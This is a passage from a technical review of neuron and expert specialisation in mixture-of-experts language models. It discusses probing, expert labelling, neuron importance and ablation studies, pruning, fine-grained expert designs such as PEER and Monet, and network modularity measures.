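| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 layers | 5,000 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 experts | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 experts | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 experts | about 310 |

The models with sparser routing also had more experts to search and fewer tokens per expert, both of which make a lucky high score more likely. Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of 80%, and the researchers picked the best one by its score on the held-out quarter of the tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about 78 test tokens per expert, and the best of its 6,144 experts would score about 95% by chance. In a dense model with 36 layers and 1,250 test tokens per layer, the best layer would score about 82%. The bias is probably smaller in practice because real experts differ in quality,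 but it works in the same direction as the reported trend.

Another difficulty is that the researchers balanced the examples before filtering the tokens, so the tokens that reach a particular expert can be unbalanced. If 95% of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on the balanced tokens of a dense layer. A search for the best expert may therefore find one where the router has already done the classification and the neuron adds little.

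The researchers acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, and they deliberately use only the tokens it sends to an expert, because the expert processes no others. This is reasonable for studying how a neuron works inside its expert, but less so for comparing it with a neuron in a dense layer, which has to distinguish the concept from everything else in the text. A fairer comparison would test each neuron on all 5,000 tokens and count its activation as zero whenever the router does not send a token to its expert.

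The comparison within the OLMo family does not fully isolate the effect of routing either, because OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons in its experts, three times as many as the 352,000 in OLMo-7B, and a model with more neurons has less need for superposition. Mixtral is also a poor representative of dense routing if, as Wang and colleagues suspect, its experts began as copies of one trained layer. The probing results support the single-neuron view for neurons inside experts, but they do not show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons' own weights.

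### Labelling whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly monosemantic and the router sends it related tokens, one sentence might describe what the whole expert does. Herbst and colleagues tested this by labelling all the experts in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they searched two million tokens of text for the passages where it contributed most. They measured its contribution to a token as the length of its output vector times the router's weight. A language model wrote a label from 20 of the 40 strongest passages. A second model then judged which of 20 passages fitted the label. Ten of these came from the remaining strong passages, and ten had activated other experts in the layer.

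Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. The labels described tasks more often than subjects. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes the brackets in LaTeX formulas, another in ERNIE-4.5 continues phrases after words such as *and*, and an early OLMoE expert completes chemical names. Some of the lowest scores came from labels that were too narrow. For instance, the labelling model described one expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but the expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as *pull* and *call*.

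These scores are hard to reconcile with Lasy and colleagues' finding that the 20 features that best predict an expert's selection fall into about eleven clusters of meaning. But the two studies examined different parts of what an expert does. The labels had to fit only the 40 strongest passages, whereas the OLMoE router selects an average expert for about 250,000 of the two million tokens. An expert could receive many unrelated kinds of token and make a large contribution to only one kind. Bills and colleagues had a similar problem with their neuron labels, many of which fitted little beyond the strongest activations.

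The researchers also tested whether the labelled experts promote the words their labels imply. They chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 prompts for each expert, using only its label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should be active on *the* and promote *room*. They then ranked the layer's experts by their direct contribution to the target word. On most prompts, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. The router did not select the labelled expert on 80% of the prompts written for other experts.

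Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE selects only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so any selected expert that helps predict the target word at all will rank in the top eight. A random expert would also go unselected on 87.5% of tokens, slightly more than the 80% for these prompts. The stronger evidence that the labels predict routing well is that the router consistently selected the labelled expert on that expert's prompts, which random selection would do only one time in eight. The experiment didn't remove any experts, so it doesn't show that the model's performance on these tasks depends on them.

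Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In the late layers of OLMoE, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The bracket-closing expert, for example, scored 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks and not in broad domains, but finer clusters will usually give higher scores whatever the experts do, because merging clusters can't raise this kind of score. The same expert's score for the tokens routed to it is more informative. That score stayed below 0.07, so the expert's input is varied even though its output is narrow. This supports viewing the expert as a group of neurons with a common function, at least for its strongest contributions.

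### Which neurons matter for which domain

Zhou and colleagues stayed with the neurons and asked which of them contribute most to each kind of text. They defined the importance of neuron i in expert e for a collection of texts D as

Iₑᵢ(D) = √( Σₜ [pₑ(t) aₑᵢ(t)]² ) × ‖wₑᵢ‖

where the sum runs over the tokens t in D.

- The router's weight, pₑ(t), ensures that a neuron gains importance only from tokens that reach its expert.
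- The activation, aₑᵢ(t), can be positive or negative, and squaring the product stops contributions of opposite sign from cancelling.
- The length of the write vector, ‖wₑᵢ‖, accounts for the fact that the same activation changes the residual stream more when the vector is long.

Suppose the router selects an expert for two tokens, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and a neuron's activations on them are 4 and −8. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 2 and −2. Their squares add up to 8, and the square root of 8 is about 2.8. If the write vector has length 2, the neuron's importance is about 5.7. This measures how much the neuron adds to the stream, which may differ from its effect on the model's answer.

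The researchers applied the formula to six MoE models and nine collections of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one collection of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only free text. They found the overlaps of 58–74% within a domain and 15–24% across domains among the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 6%.

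Some of these neurons are tied to a format more than to a subject. Averaged over several selection rates, the sets for free text and for multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 35% of their neurons, while sets from two samples in the same format shared 61% for free text and 67% for multiple choice. "Medical neuron" would therefore be a misleading name for many neurons in the medical sets.

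### How much of the difference comes from the router

Because the router tends to send similar texts to the same experts, Zhou and colleagues tested in several ways how much of the overlap it explains. Their baseline, which fixes how many neurons each expert supplies, is

expected overlap = (1/k) Σₑ cₑ cₑ′ / N

Here k is the size of each set, N is the number of neurons in an expert, and cₑ and cₑ′ are the numbers that expert e supplies to the two samples. If an expert has 1,000 neurons and supplies 200 to each sample, the samples should share 40 neurons by chance. The real overlap was higher than this baseline in all six models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it was 66%, compared with an expected 38%.

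The baseline shows that the same neurons recur within an expert, but those neurons could be large for every kind of text. To check this, the researchers calculated how much two domains would overlap if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for both. If an expert supplied 100 neurons to medicine and 60 to code, for example, all 60 would be among the 100. The predicted overlap between domains is 29–49%, about twice the observed 15–24%. Different domains therefore depend on different neurons even within the experts they share. This is good evidence that whole experts are too coarse a unit for describing specialisation.

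Differences in vocabulary explain little of the gap between the overlap within domains and the overlap across them. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only the tokens that appeared in every sample, which left between 6 and 11 distinct tokens in each model, the gap was still 74–91% of its original size. So the same token makes different neurons important in a medical text and in a piece of code.

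How often the router selects an expert matters more. Dividing each neuron's importance by the square root of the number of tokens its expert received gives its typical contribution per token. This correction reduced the gap from 43–51 percentage points to 27–40, leaving between 56% and 93% of the original gap, depending on the model. The neurons' own responses thus account for most of the difference between domains, although the router still determines which tokens reach them.

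The study did not include a dense model, so its results don't show that routing made the neurons more specialised. They do, however, allow a rough check on the trend Herbst and colleagues report. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B selects 8 of its 256 experts, while OLMoE selects 8 of 64. If sparser routing produced more specialised neurons, Qwen3.5 should have the larger gap between domains, but its gap was 47 points and OLMoE's was 51. The trend therefore doesn't appear on this measure, though the models differ in many other ways, and a neuron can become less polysemantic without becoming more specific to a domain as broad as medicine.

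### Domain neurons in mixed experts

A domain's neurons are spread unevenly across experts but not confined to a few. In the six models, the 10% of experts with the most selected neurons held 42–74% of a domain's set. Zhou and colleagues also examined the neurons they had selected for only one of the nine collections, which made up 28–40% of an average set. For each collection, the experts with a disproportionate share of these exclusive neurons were 13–23% of all experts and held 66–83% of those neurons.

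With nine collections, those percentages mean that an average expert has a disproportionate share of the neurons for between one and two of them, along with some neurons for others. The router sent more of a collection's text to the experts with a disproportionate share of its neurons. Their share of that collection's tokens was 4 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of other text. This could explain why some researchers find experts associated with certain domains while others find no domain experts. An expert can hold many of the neurons for medicine and receive more medical text than usual, while also handling other subjects and receiving mostly non-medical text.

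This result favours a version of the group view in which each domain depends on a group of neurons spread across many experts, and each expert contributes to several groups. The result is also compatible with the feature view, because the researchers scored only individual neurons and did not look for directions that combine them.

### Removing and keeping neurons

Zhou and colleagues next removed the top 10% of neurons for one collection at a time. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on four tests. HumanEval involves writing short programs, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. C-Eval has multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best fits a description of everyday events. Apart from the randomly chosen neurons, those removed in each row came from the collections that matched the test.

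| Test | Full model | Free-text neurons removed | Multiple-choice neurons removed | Random 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 98.2 | 0.0 | – | 93.3 |
| GSM8K | 97.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 96.6 |
| C-Eval | 84.4 | 76.8 | 37.4 | 82.8 |
| HellaSwag | 82.6 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 80.8 |

Removing the matching neurons did much more damage than removing random ones, so the importance formula was a good guide to which neurons the models needed. In the six models, removing the neurons for code or mathematics reduced the programming and mathematics scores to nearly zero, while removing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

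It is much less clear that the neurons serve only that domain. The researchers tested each altered model only on matching tasks, so they don't report how well a model without its mathematics neurons writes code or answers questions in Chinese. The removed sets also included neurons that other domains use. Han and colleagues did compare domains in their ablations, so their study remains better evidence of specificity.

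Scores near zero may also exaggerate the damage to a particular skill. Writing a program or a worked solution takes many correct tokens in a row, so any general damage can ruin it. When the researchers removed a random quarter of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, its HumanEval score fell from 87% to less than 1%. The Chinese results for Qwen3.5 show more specific damage. Removing the neurons for Chinese free text lowered its C-Eval score by 8 points, but removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47. Both sets concern Chinese, so a general loss of the language would not explain the difference. In three of the other models, however, both removals brought the score close to chance.

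A test score alone can mislead. In Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, removing the neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on a medical test from 15% to 46%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The altered model answered mostly "yes" or "no", which happened to be right more often, but it got every question wrong where the correct answer was "maybe".

The researchers also used the formula to shrink models, keeping the neurons that were important for at least some of eleven domains and deleting the rest. One version added up each neuron's importance across the domains. The other rescaled the scores so that every domain had the same total, then used each neuron's highest score, which protects neurons that matter for only one domain. With a quarter of the expert neurons deleted, the models kept 90–98% of their performance on average. With half deleted,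 models pruned using the first version kept 61–88% and needed 36–43% less memory.

Deleting neurons did not consistently work better than deleting whole experts, which is evidence against neurons always being the better unit. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with three quarters of the capacity retained, the rescaled version of neuron deletion averaged 71.9 on eleven tests, against 69.0 for REAP, which deletes entire experts. The two were almost equal when scores were averaged over 13 tests relative to the original scores. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with half the capacity retained, REAP scored 60.8 and the two neuron methods 52.7 and 40.2. REAP did especially well on tasks that required writing. Neurons may work best when the rest of their expert is present, as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggested for the groups in T5, but REAP and the neuron methods also used different texts to decide what to keep, which could have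 affected the scores.

The text used to rank neurons can greatly affect which abilities survive pruning. When Zhou and colleagues halved Qwen3-30B-A3B, it scored 0.6 on HumanEval if they used all eleven collections of text and 63.4 if they used only the five collections of free text. So a model's ability to program can depend on which half of its neurons remains, and a single ranking for all purposes can delete neurons that one purpose needs.

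### Specialisation during training

Zhou and colleagues also tracked how important each neuron was during training. They ranked every neuron in a layer by its importance for a domain and compared the rankings across successive checkpoints. They did the same for experts, scoring each expert by the total importance of its neurons.

| Model | Successive copies, neurons | Successive copies, experts | First and last copy, neurons | First and last copy, experts |
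|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| OpenMoE | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The figures are rank correlations during pre-training, where 1 means that the order did not change. Neurons' rankings changed more than experts' rankings did from one copy to the next, and the paper describes the experts' rankings as comparatively stable. This holds only over short intervals, however, because over all of pre-training the experts' rankings changed almost as much as the neurons' did.

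As with the groups in T5, averaging must explain part of the difference between neurons and experts, but the neurons' changes are more than noise. The researchers used one set of texts to find 240 cases in OLMoE where a layer's neurons changed order noticeably while the router moved no more than 5% of its tokens between experts. The same was true of 209 of these cases on new texts. The largest changes also went in the same direction on both sets of texts 89% of the time. Neurons can therefore exchange roles inside an expert while the router uses that expert about as often as before.

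The amount of specialisation barely changed during most of OLMoE's training. After 20 billion of roughly five trillion training tokens, two samples from the same domain already shared 71% of their top neurons, compared with 21% for samples from different domains. The gap stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points until the end of training, including the later stages that taught the model to follow instructions. In Instella, another open MoE model, the largest change in the neurons' order after pre-training came when the developers first trained the model on example answers, with little change after that.

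This favours the group view over the single-neuron view, and resembles the early settling of groups in T5. A domain has a distinct set of neurons almost from the start, but many neurons in that set are later replaced. A neuron's rank can also change because it becomes more or less important for every domain, so a low correlation between the first and last copies does not prove that neurons moved from one subject to another. The constant gap could also have a simpler source. If the router separates domains early and each expert's neurons respond unequally to whatever they receive, distinct sets will appear long before any neuron has settled into a lasting role.

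## What happens when experts shrink towards one neuron

If neurons are small experts, a router should be able to choose among them one at a time. A few researchers have built models that do this. With the same amount of computation, these models predict text at least as well as models with large experts. But they are hard to run quickly on current hardware, and their neurons may differ from the ones a dense layer learns.

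### Dividing the same neurons more finely

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) defines granularity, G, as the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. Each token uses G experts, so the number of active neurons does not depend on G. The expansion rate, E, is the size of the whole MoE layer divided by the size of the ordinary layer, so the number of experts is G × E.

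Suppose the ordinary layer has 4,096 neurons and E is 16, so the MoE layer has 65,536 neurons. In every row of the table, the MoE layer uses 4,096 of them for each token. The last column compares the multiplications needed to score all the experts with those needed to compute the selected ones, assuming gated neurons.

| Granularity | Experts | Neurons per expert | Experts per token | Possible combinations | Cost of scoring, relative to computing |
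|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4,096 | 1 | 16 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 64 | 1,024 | 4 | 635,376 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 256 | 256 | 16 | about 10²⁵ | 2% |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 1 | 4,096 | a number with 6,652 digits | 533% |

Smaller experts let the router match the active neurons to the token more closely. But when each expert is a single neuron, scoring the experts takes more than five times as much computation as running the selected ones. The router would be as large as the gate matrix of a dense layer with 65,536 neurons, which removes most of the benefit of selecting neurons before computing them.

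### A scaling law for granularity

Krajewski and colleagues trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters, varying G from 1 to 16 and keeping E at 64. They fitted the loss with

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Only g/G^γ depends on granularity, with g = 2.1 and γ = 0.58. For comparison, a is 18.1.

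For the largest model, the formula predicts that raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss by about 0.13, and that raising it further could lower the loss by at most another 0.03. Most of the predicted benefit therefore comes well before experts shrink to single neurons. This limit is uncertain because no model in the study had G above 16. The researchers also included the constant a partly because they assumed that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense one with the same total number of parameters.

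When the paper appeared, developers usually made each expert as wide as a full feed-forward layer. Krajewski and colleagues concluded that this was almost never the best choice, and many later models have used narrower experts.

### What more combinations allow

*The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) proves that using more experts per token lets a layer compute functions that it otherwise could not. The paper illustrates this with three topics and three languages. A model that uses one expert per token needs nine experts to cover every pairing of topic and language, but if it uses two per token, six are enough, one for each topic and one for each language.

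The theorem compares a layer that uses k of its m experts with another that uses k′ of m′ and has the same number of active parameters. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k experts from m. If m is large enough relative to k, and

C(m′, k′) < c × C(m, k)^0.99

for a small constant c, then the first layer can compute some function f that the second can't approximate well. Whatever function f′ the second layer computes, the average of |f(x) − f′(x)|² is more than c times the average of |f(x)|².

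In the proof's simplest case, each expert outputs a fixed vector. The router divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each combination of experts, and the layer's output in a region is the sum of the selected vectors. With well-chosen vectors, these sums are far enough apart that a layer with many fewer combinations can't match them all. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet extend the result to linear and ReLU experts, for inputs that follow a normal distribution or are spread evenly through a ball.

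DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts, which gives over 4 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations. The theorem suggests that a layer using one expert per token might need around 10¹⁴ experts to match it, but this is a rough guide because the researchers did not calculate c.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a function, or that predicting text requires one. It also doesn't show that small experts specialise, because the proof uses random router vectors and random experts. The theorem leaves out the router's own parameters, which is reasonable only if a layer has many more active neurons than experts, but a layer with single-neuron experts has fewer active neurons than experts.

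### Finding 16 neurons among a million

In *Mixture of A Million Experts*, Xu Owen He (2024) uses a method called product keys to avoid most of the computation needed to score experts. The resulting layer, PEER, has 1,048,576 experts, each a single neuron with a read vector, an activation function and a write vector. Every expert also has a key, which the router uses to find it.

The keys are not independent. PEER stores two lists of 1,024 half-length vectors, and each key joins one vector from the first list to one from the second. This gives 1,024 × 1,024 keys. To use them, the layer turns the token's vector into a query and splits it into halves, q₁ and q₂. The score of the key made from cᵢ and dⱼ is

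q₁ · cᵢ + q₂ · dⱼ

The layer finds the 16 highest-scoring vectors in each list, forms the 256 possible pairs, and keeps the best 16. This can't miss a better key, because if cᵢ is outside the top 16 in its list, pairing each of those 16 with the same dⱼ gives 16 keys that score at least as well as the pair of cᵢ and dⱼ.

A full search would require 1,048,576 full-length dot products. Product keys reduce this to 2,048 half-length dot products, equivalent to 1,024 full-length ones, plus 256 additions. PEER repeats the search with eight separate queries, each selecting 16 neurons, so each token uses 128 neurons.

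Xu Owen He compared several kinds of layer by replacing a transformer's middle feed-forward layer with each one and leaving the others dense. The MoE layer had 128 experts, each as wide as the original layer. The product-key memory used the same search as PEER but retrieved stored vectors instead of neurons. The table shows perplexity on web text for the best model of each kind at two training budgets, measured in arithmetic operations.

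| Layer | 6 × 10¹⁸ operations | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 |
| MoE | 21.41 | 17.12 |
| Product-key memory | 21.92 | 17.36 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 |

PEER had the lowest perplexity at both budgets. But the MoE layer in the comparison had very wide experts, so the result doesn't show that single neurons are better than the moderately narrow experts that many developers now use. The total number of neurons also matters. With 128 active neurons in every case, increasing the number of experts from about 16,000 to a million lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64. The model used almost all of the million experts at least once, but used some more often than others. The paper reports how often the model used its experts, but not what they responded to.

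### Selecting neurons inside experts

Cheng and colleagues wanted to select single neurons without a larger router. In their design, Mixture of Neuron Experts, an ordinary router first selects whole experts. Each selected expert computes the gate values of all its neurons, and only the neurons with the largest values go on to use their up and write vectors. If an expert keeps a quarter of its neurons, it uses all of its gate matrix and a quarter of the other two, which is half of its weights:

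⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½

The saving can never exceed two thirds, the same limit as in a dense gated layer.

The researchers trained models with 925 million parameters and tested them on ten tasks. One task, WNLI, has only 71 questions and strongly affects the averages. On the other nine, an ordinary MoE model averaged 43.9%. The version that selects neurons by their gate values averaged 43.8% with half as many active expert parameters. When it kept neurons at random instead, it averaged only 41.0%, so the gate values are a good guide to which neurons matter.

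With the same number of active parameters, the new design selected twice as many experts and did slightly better, averaging 44.0% across the nine tasks. Adding a balancing term that encourages each expert to use all its neurons raised the average to 44.7%. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary MoE averaged 49.8%, while the new design averaged 51.4% without the balancing term and 51.0% with it.

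### Single neurons without an activation function

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, went further than PEER by removing the activation function from each expert. The layer, called sgatlin, uses product keys to select neurons and computes

y = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) (uᵢ · x) wᵢ

where i runs over the selected neurons and sᵢ(x) is the router's score for neuron i. This is almost the formula for an ordinary gated layer. The score is a linear function of x, just as gᵢ · x is, but the layer keeps the highest scores and drops the rest instead of passing them all through Swish. A neuron in sgatlin is therefore close to an ordinary gated neuron whose gate vector belongs to a router. Once the scores are fixed, the rest of the layer is linear, which makes it easier to analyse.

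Schug replaced every feed-forward layer with sgatlin in models of up to four billion parameters. At four training budgets of up to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, sgatlin was competitive with or better than dense layers, PEER and an MoE layer that used 2 of its 16 experts. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters were active for each token. Adding an activation function to the neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. This makes sense if the neurons work like gated ones, because the up projection of a gated neuron has no activation function either.

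To study interpretability, Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and analyzed the whole set of neurons selected for each token, along with their scores. The model used similar sets for similar words. For instance, the sets for names were close to those for pronouns, and the closest sets to the one for *dog* included those for *kitten*, *bunny* and *mouse*.

Schug then took pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The turtle was" and replaced the neuron scores in one with those from the other. This moved the model's prediction moderately towards the adjective that suited the other noun. The effect was larger when Schug changed the scores at the noun than at the last word, and much larger for all layers together than for any one layer.

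These results support the group view more than the single-neuron view, even though each expert is one neuron. The meaningful unit in the analysis is a combination of neurons, and Schug did not test whether individual neurons had identifiable functions. Part of the grouping also comes from the search method, because neurons that share half of a product key tend to be active together.

### Why deployed models have hundreds of experts

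Cheng and colleagues list 256 experts per layer in DeepSeek-V3, 384 in Kimi K2 and 512 in Qwen3-Next. They attribute the limit on the number of experts to the size of the router and to communication between devices. Developers spread the experts of a large model over many devices, so the model must send each token's vector to the devices that hold its experts. Dividing the experts more finely can mean sending each vector to more devices.

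Routing overhead can matter even at moderate granularity. When Krajewski and colleagues measured actual training time for a small model, G = 8 gave the best results. At G = 16, the extra routing overhead outweighed the improvement in loss.

Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, point out that memory is also a bottleneck. A standard router writes a score for every expert to memory, then reads the scores back to find the highest ones. Their router compresses the token's vector to a short list of numbers, then compares this list with an equally short one for each expert. If the vector has 2,048 dimensions and the list has 16 numbers, the model can have about 128 times as many experts for the same computation. A custom program keeps only the best scores found so far, so it never stores the full set.

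For the same number of operations, this design processed prompts about as fast as an ordinary MoE model with far fewer experts, and much faster than PEER. The extra experts improved answers to questions that depend on factual knowledge but made no difference to reasoning. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers act as memories, although each expert in these models was a small block of neurons rather than a single neuron.

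Schug also acknowledges that doing fewer operations does not directly reduce running time on current hardware. The limit of a few hundred experts therefore reflects engineering constraints and is not evidence that a layer naturally has a few hundred specialists.

### Designs meant to be readable

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) makes experts small mainly so that people can understand and remove them. It builds its 262,144 experts per layer from far fewer separate parts, pairing each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves. In one version, the first half holds the read vectors and the second half holds the write vectors, so two experts with the same first half respond to the same patterns and differ only in what they write. Removing one expert leaves both of its halves available to other experts.

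The better of Monet's two versions performed slightly worse than dense models of similar total size. At three sizes, its average accuracy on eight tests was 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1%, compared with 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0% for the dense models.

To test whether knowledge of a subject was confined to certain experts, Park and colleagues divided the MMLU knowledge test into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly there as in any other domain. They removed each domain's experts in turn, and ran a similar test on OLMoE and a dense model built like Llama. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

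| Model | Loss in the chosen domain | Loss in the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense model | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Monet has by far the best separation. However, the researchers removed an average of only 2.2% of Monet's experts for each domain but 6% of the dense model's neurons, and removing more is likely to cause more side effects. No expert in OLMoE met the rule for belonging to a domain, so the researchers removed the most active one instead. Monet scored only about 35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A loss of 2.7 points is about a quarter of its accuracy above chance, so most of its knowledge of a domain remained.

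The results for programming languages are clearer. The researchers scored a version of Monet trained on code by the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts. Removing one language's experts lowered the score by 9 to 31 percentage points in that language and by an average of less than 2 points in the others. Toxic language was harder to isolate. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general tests. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56%, but general performance also fell slightly.

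MoE-X, described by Yang and colleagues in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), keeps larger experts and makes the activity of the neurons inside them sparse. It treats an MoE layer as one very wide layer and uses ReLU in the experts, and its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. The paper reports better perplexity than GPT-2 and units that were easier to interpret than the features of sparse autoencoders. The readable unit in MoE-X is therefore a neuron inside an expert, rather than a whole expert as in Monet.

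The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues has no experts, but it also selects individual neurons, keeping eight per layer. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the full model's probability for *eat*. Across 15 other prompts, the median was 12 neurons, and all but one prompt required at most 50. These sets are much smaller than the roughly 200 neurons Arora and colleagues needed in Llama, but each covers a single prediction by a small model trained on simple stories.

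Such strict selection doesn't have to make a model much worse. Korznikov and colleagues compared 35 models and found that a layer with 8 active neurons instead of 64 had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss.

### Whether dense neurons are similar

All these models were trained with selection from the start, and selection changes what neurons learn. The best evidence comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who found a gap in readability between their sparse model and a dense model of equal width trained on the same data, in the same order, with the same random seed. A dense layer can use many neurons at once to correct each other's unwanted contributions, but a layer limited to eight active neurons can do little of this. Readable neurons in a sparse model are therefore weak evidence that dense neurons are readable.

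Dense layers may still compute nearly the same thing as sparse ones. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) argues that MoE layers with few active experts can approximate the dense layers of trained language models well, and supports this with experiments on such models. But a good approximation can use different units, as the sparse autoencoder of Korznikov and colleagues did.

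A more direct test would leave a dense layer's neurons unchanged and train a small router to predict which of them will matter for each token. MoEfication did this for groups of 32 neurons. Success with single neurons would show that a router can select them in advance, but it would not show that they are specialists, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things could be just as predictable as one that responds to only one.

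## What neuron specialisation implies about modularity

A network might not be modular even if each of its neurons had a single function. Modularity also depends on how the parts connect, and on what happens when someone removes, changes or reuses one. Researchers usually apply four criteria, which support different practical uses.

| Criterion | Practical use |
|---|---|
| Parts have dense connections inside and sparse connections outside | Auditing part by part, because little passes between the parts |
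| Each part has one function | Auditing, and deciding what to prune |
| Removing or changing a part does no wider damage | Pruning, removing a capability, editing without side effects |
| The network reuses a part wherever it needs that function | Editing once, with effect everywhere |

A specialised neuron meets the second criterion. Whether it meets the others depends on the rest of the network.

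### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of the first criterion. Simon describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature.

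Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is therefore enough. In a matrix of the rates of heat flow between all pairs of cubicles, ordered by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are small or zero. A neural network would be nearly decomposable if some ordering of its neurons produced blocks like these.

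Another of Simon's examples illustrates the value of independent parts. Opening a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about fifty billion billion attempts by trial and error. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, one can set the dials separately in about 500 attempts.

### Measuring how well a network divides

The best-known measure of the first criterion is the modularity Q. It compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random. For a division into two groups, Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, defines it as

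Q = (1/4m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) sᵢsⱼ

Here m is the number of connections in the network, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. The number of connections at node i is kᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the node's group.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are seven edges, so m = 7. Four of the corners have two edges each, and the two joined corners have three. If each triangle is a group, six edges lie inside groups and one runs between them. The sum counts every edge twice, so the A terms come to 2 × (6 − 1) = 10. The other terms cancel because the corners of each triangle have seven edge ends in total. Therefore

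Q = 10/28 ≈ 0.357

Subtracting the expected share of edges inside groups, ½, from the actual share, 6/7, gives the same figure. A worse division has a lower Q. Moving one of the joined corners into the other group reduces Q to about 0.12, and putting all six corners in one group reduces it to zero.

Newman divided the friendship network of a karate club that split in two after a dispute, and the resulting groups matched the real factions exactly. Researchers who cluster neurons hope for a similar match between connections and function. But *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* points out that an algorithm that looks for groups will find some even in a completely random network. Any measure of clustering therefore needs a random baseline.

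### Why specialised neurons may not form modules

In a simple network, the connection between two neurons is a single weight. In a transformer, the neurons of different layers interact through the residual stream. For a ReLU neuron j in a later layer, ignoring the rescaling of the stream, the input is

rⱼ · x = rⱼ · x₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ (rⱼ · wᵢ) + contributions from attention

where x₀ is the token's initial vector and i runs over all the neurons in earlier layers. The number rⱼ · wᵢ is the strength of the direct connection from neuron i to neuron j, and it is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. In a model the size of Mistral 7B, 444,416 earlier neurons contribute to the input of the last feed-forward layer, through a stream of only 4,096 dimensions.

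Neurons in the same layer don't take input from each other, so a group within one layer has no direct internal connections. A module that meets the first criterion must therefore span several layers, and the neurons outside it must write little along the directions its members read. Specialisation doesn't guarantee this, because it describes when a neuron is active, not which later neurons it affects.

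Suppose the stream has two dimensions and neuron A, which is active only on French text, has the write vector (0.8, 0.6). Two later neurons, B and C, have read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). B promotes French words, and C helps to close quotation marks. When A's activation is 2, it adds (1.6, 1.2) to the stream, which raises B's input by 1.6 and C's by 1.2. Training will have adjusted C to this extra input, so removing A may stop the model from closing quotation marks correctly in French, even though A responds only to the language.

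Perpendicular vectors don't completely isolate neurons, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer. Removing one neuron's contribution therefore slightly changes the input of every later neuron.

In practice, most of these connections may be too weak to matter. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested how many earlier components a neuron needs. They ranked the components by

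(rⱼ · wᵢ)² × Var(aᵢ)

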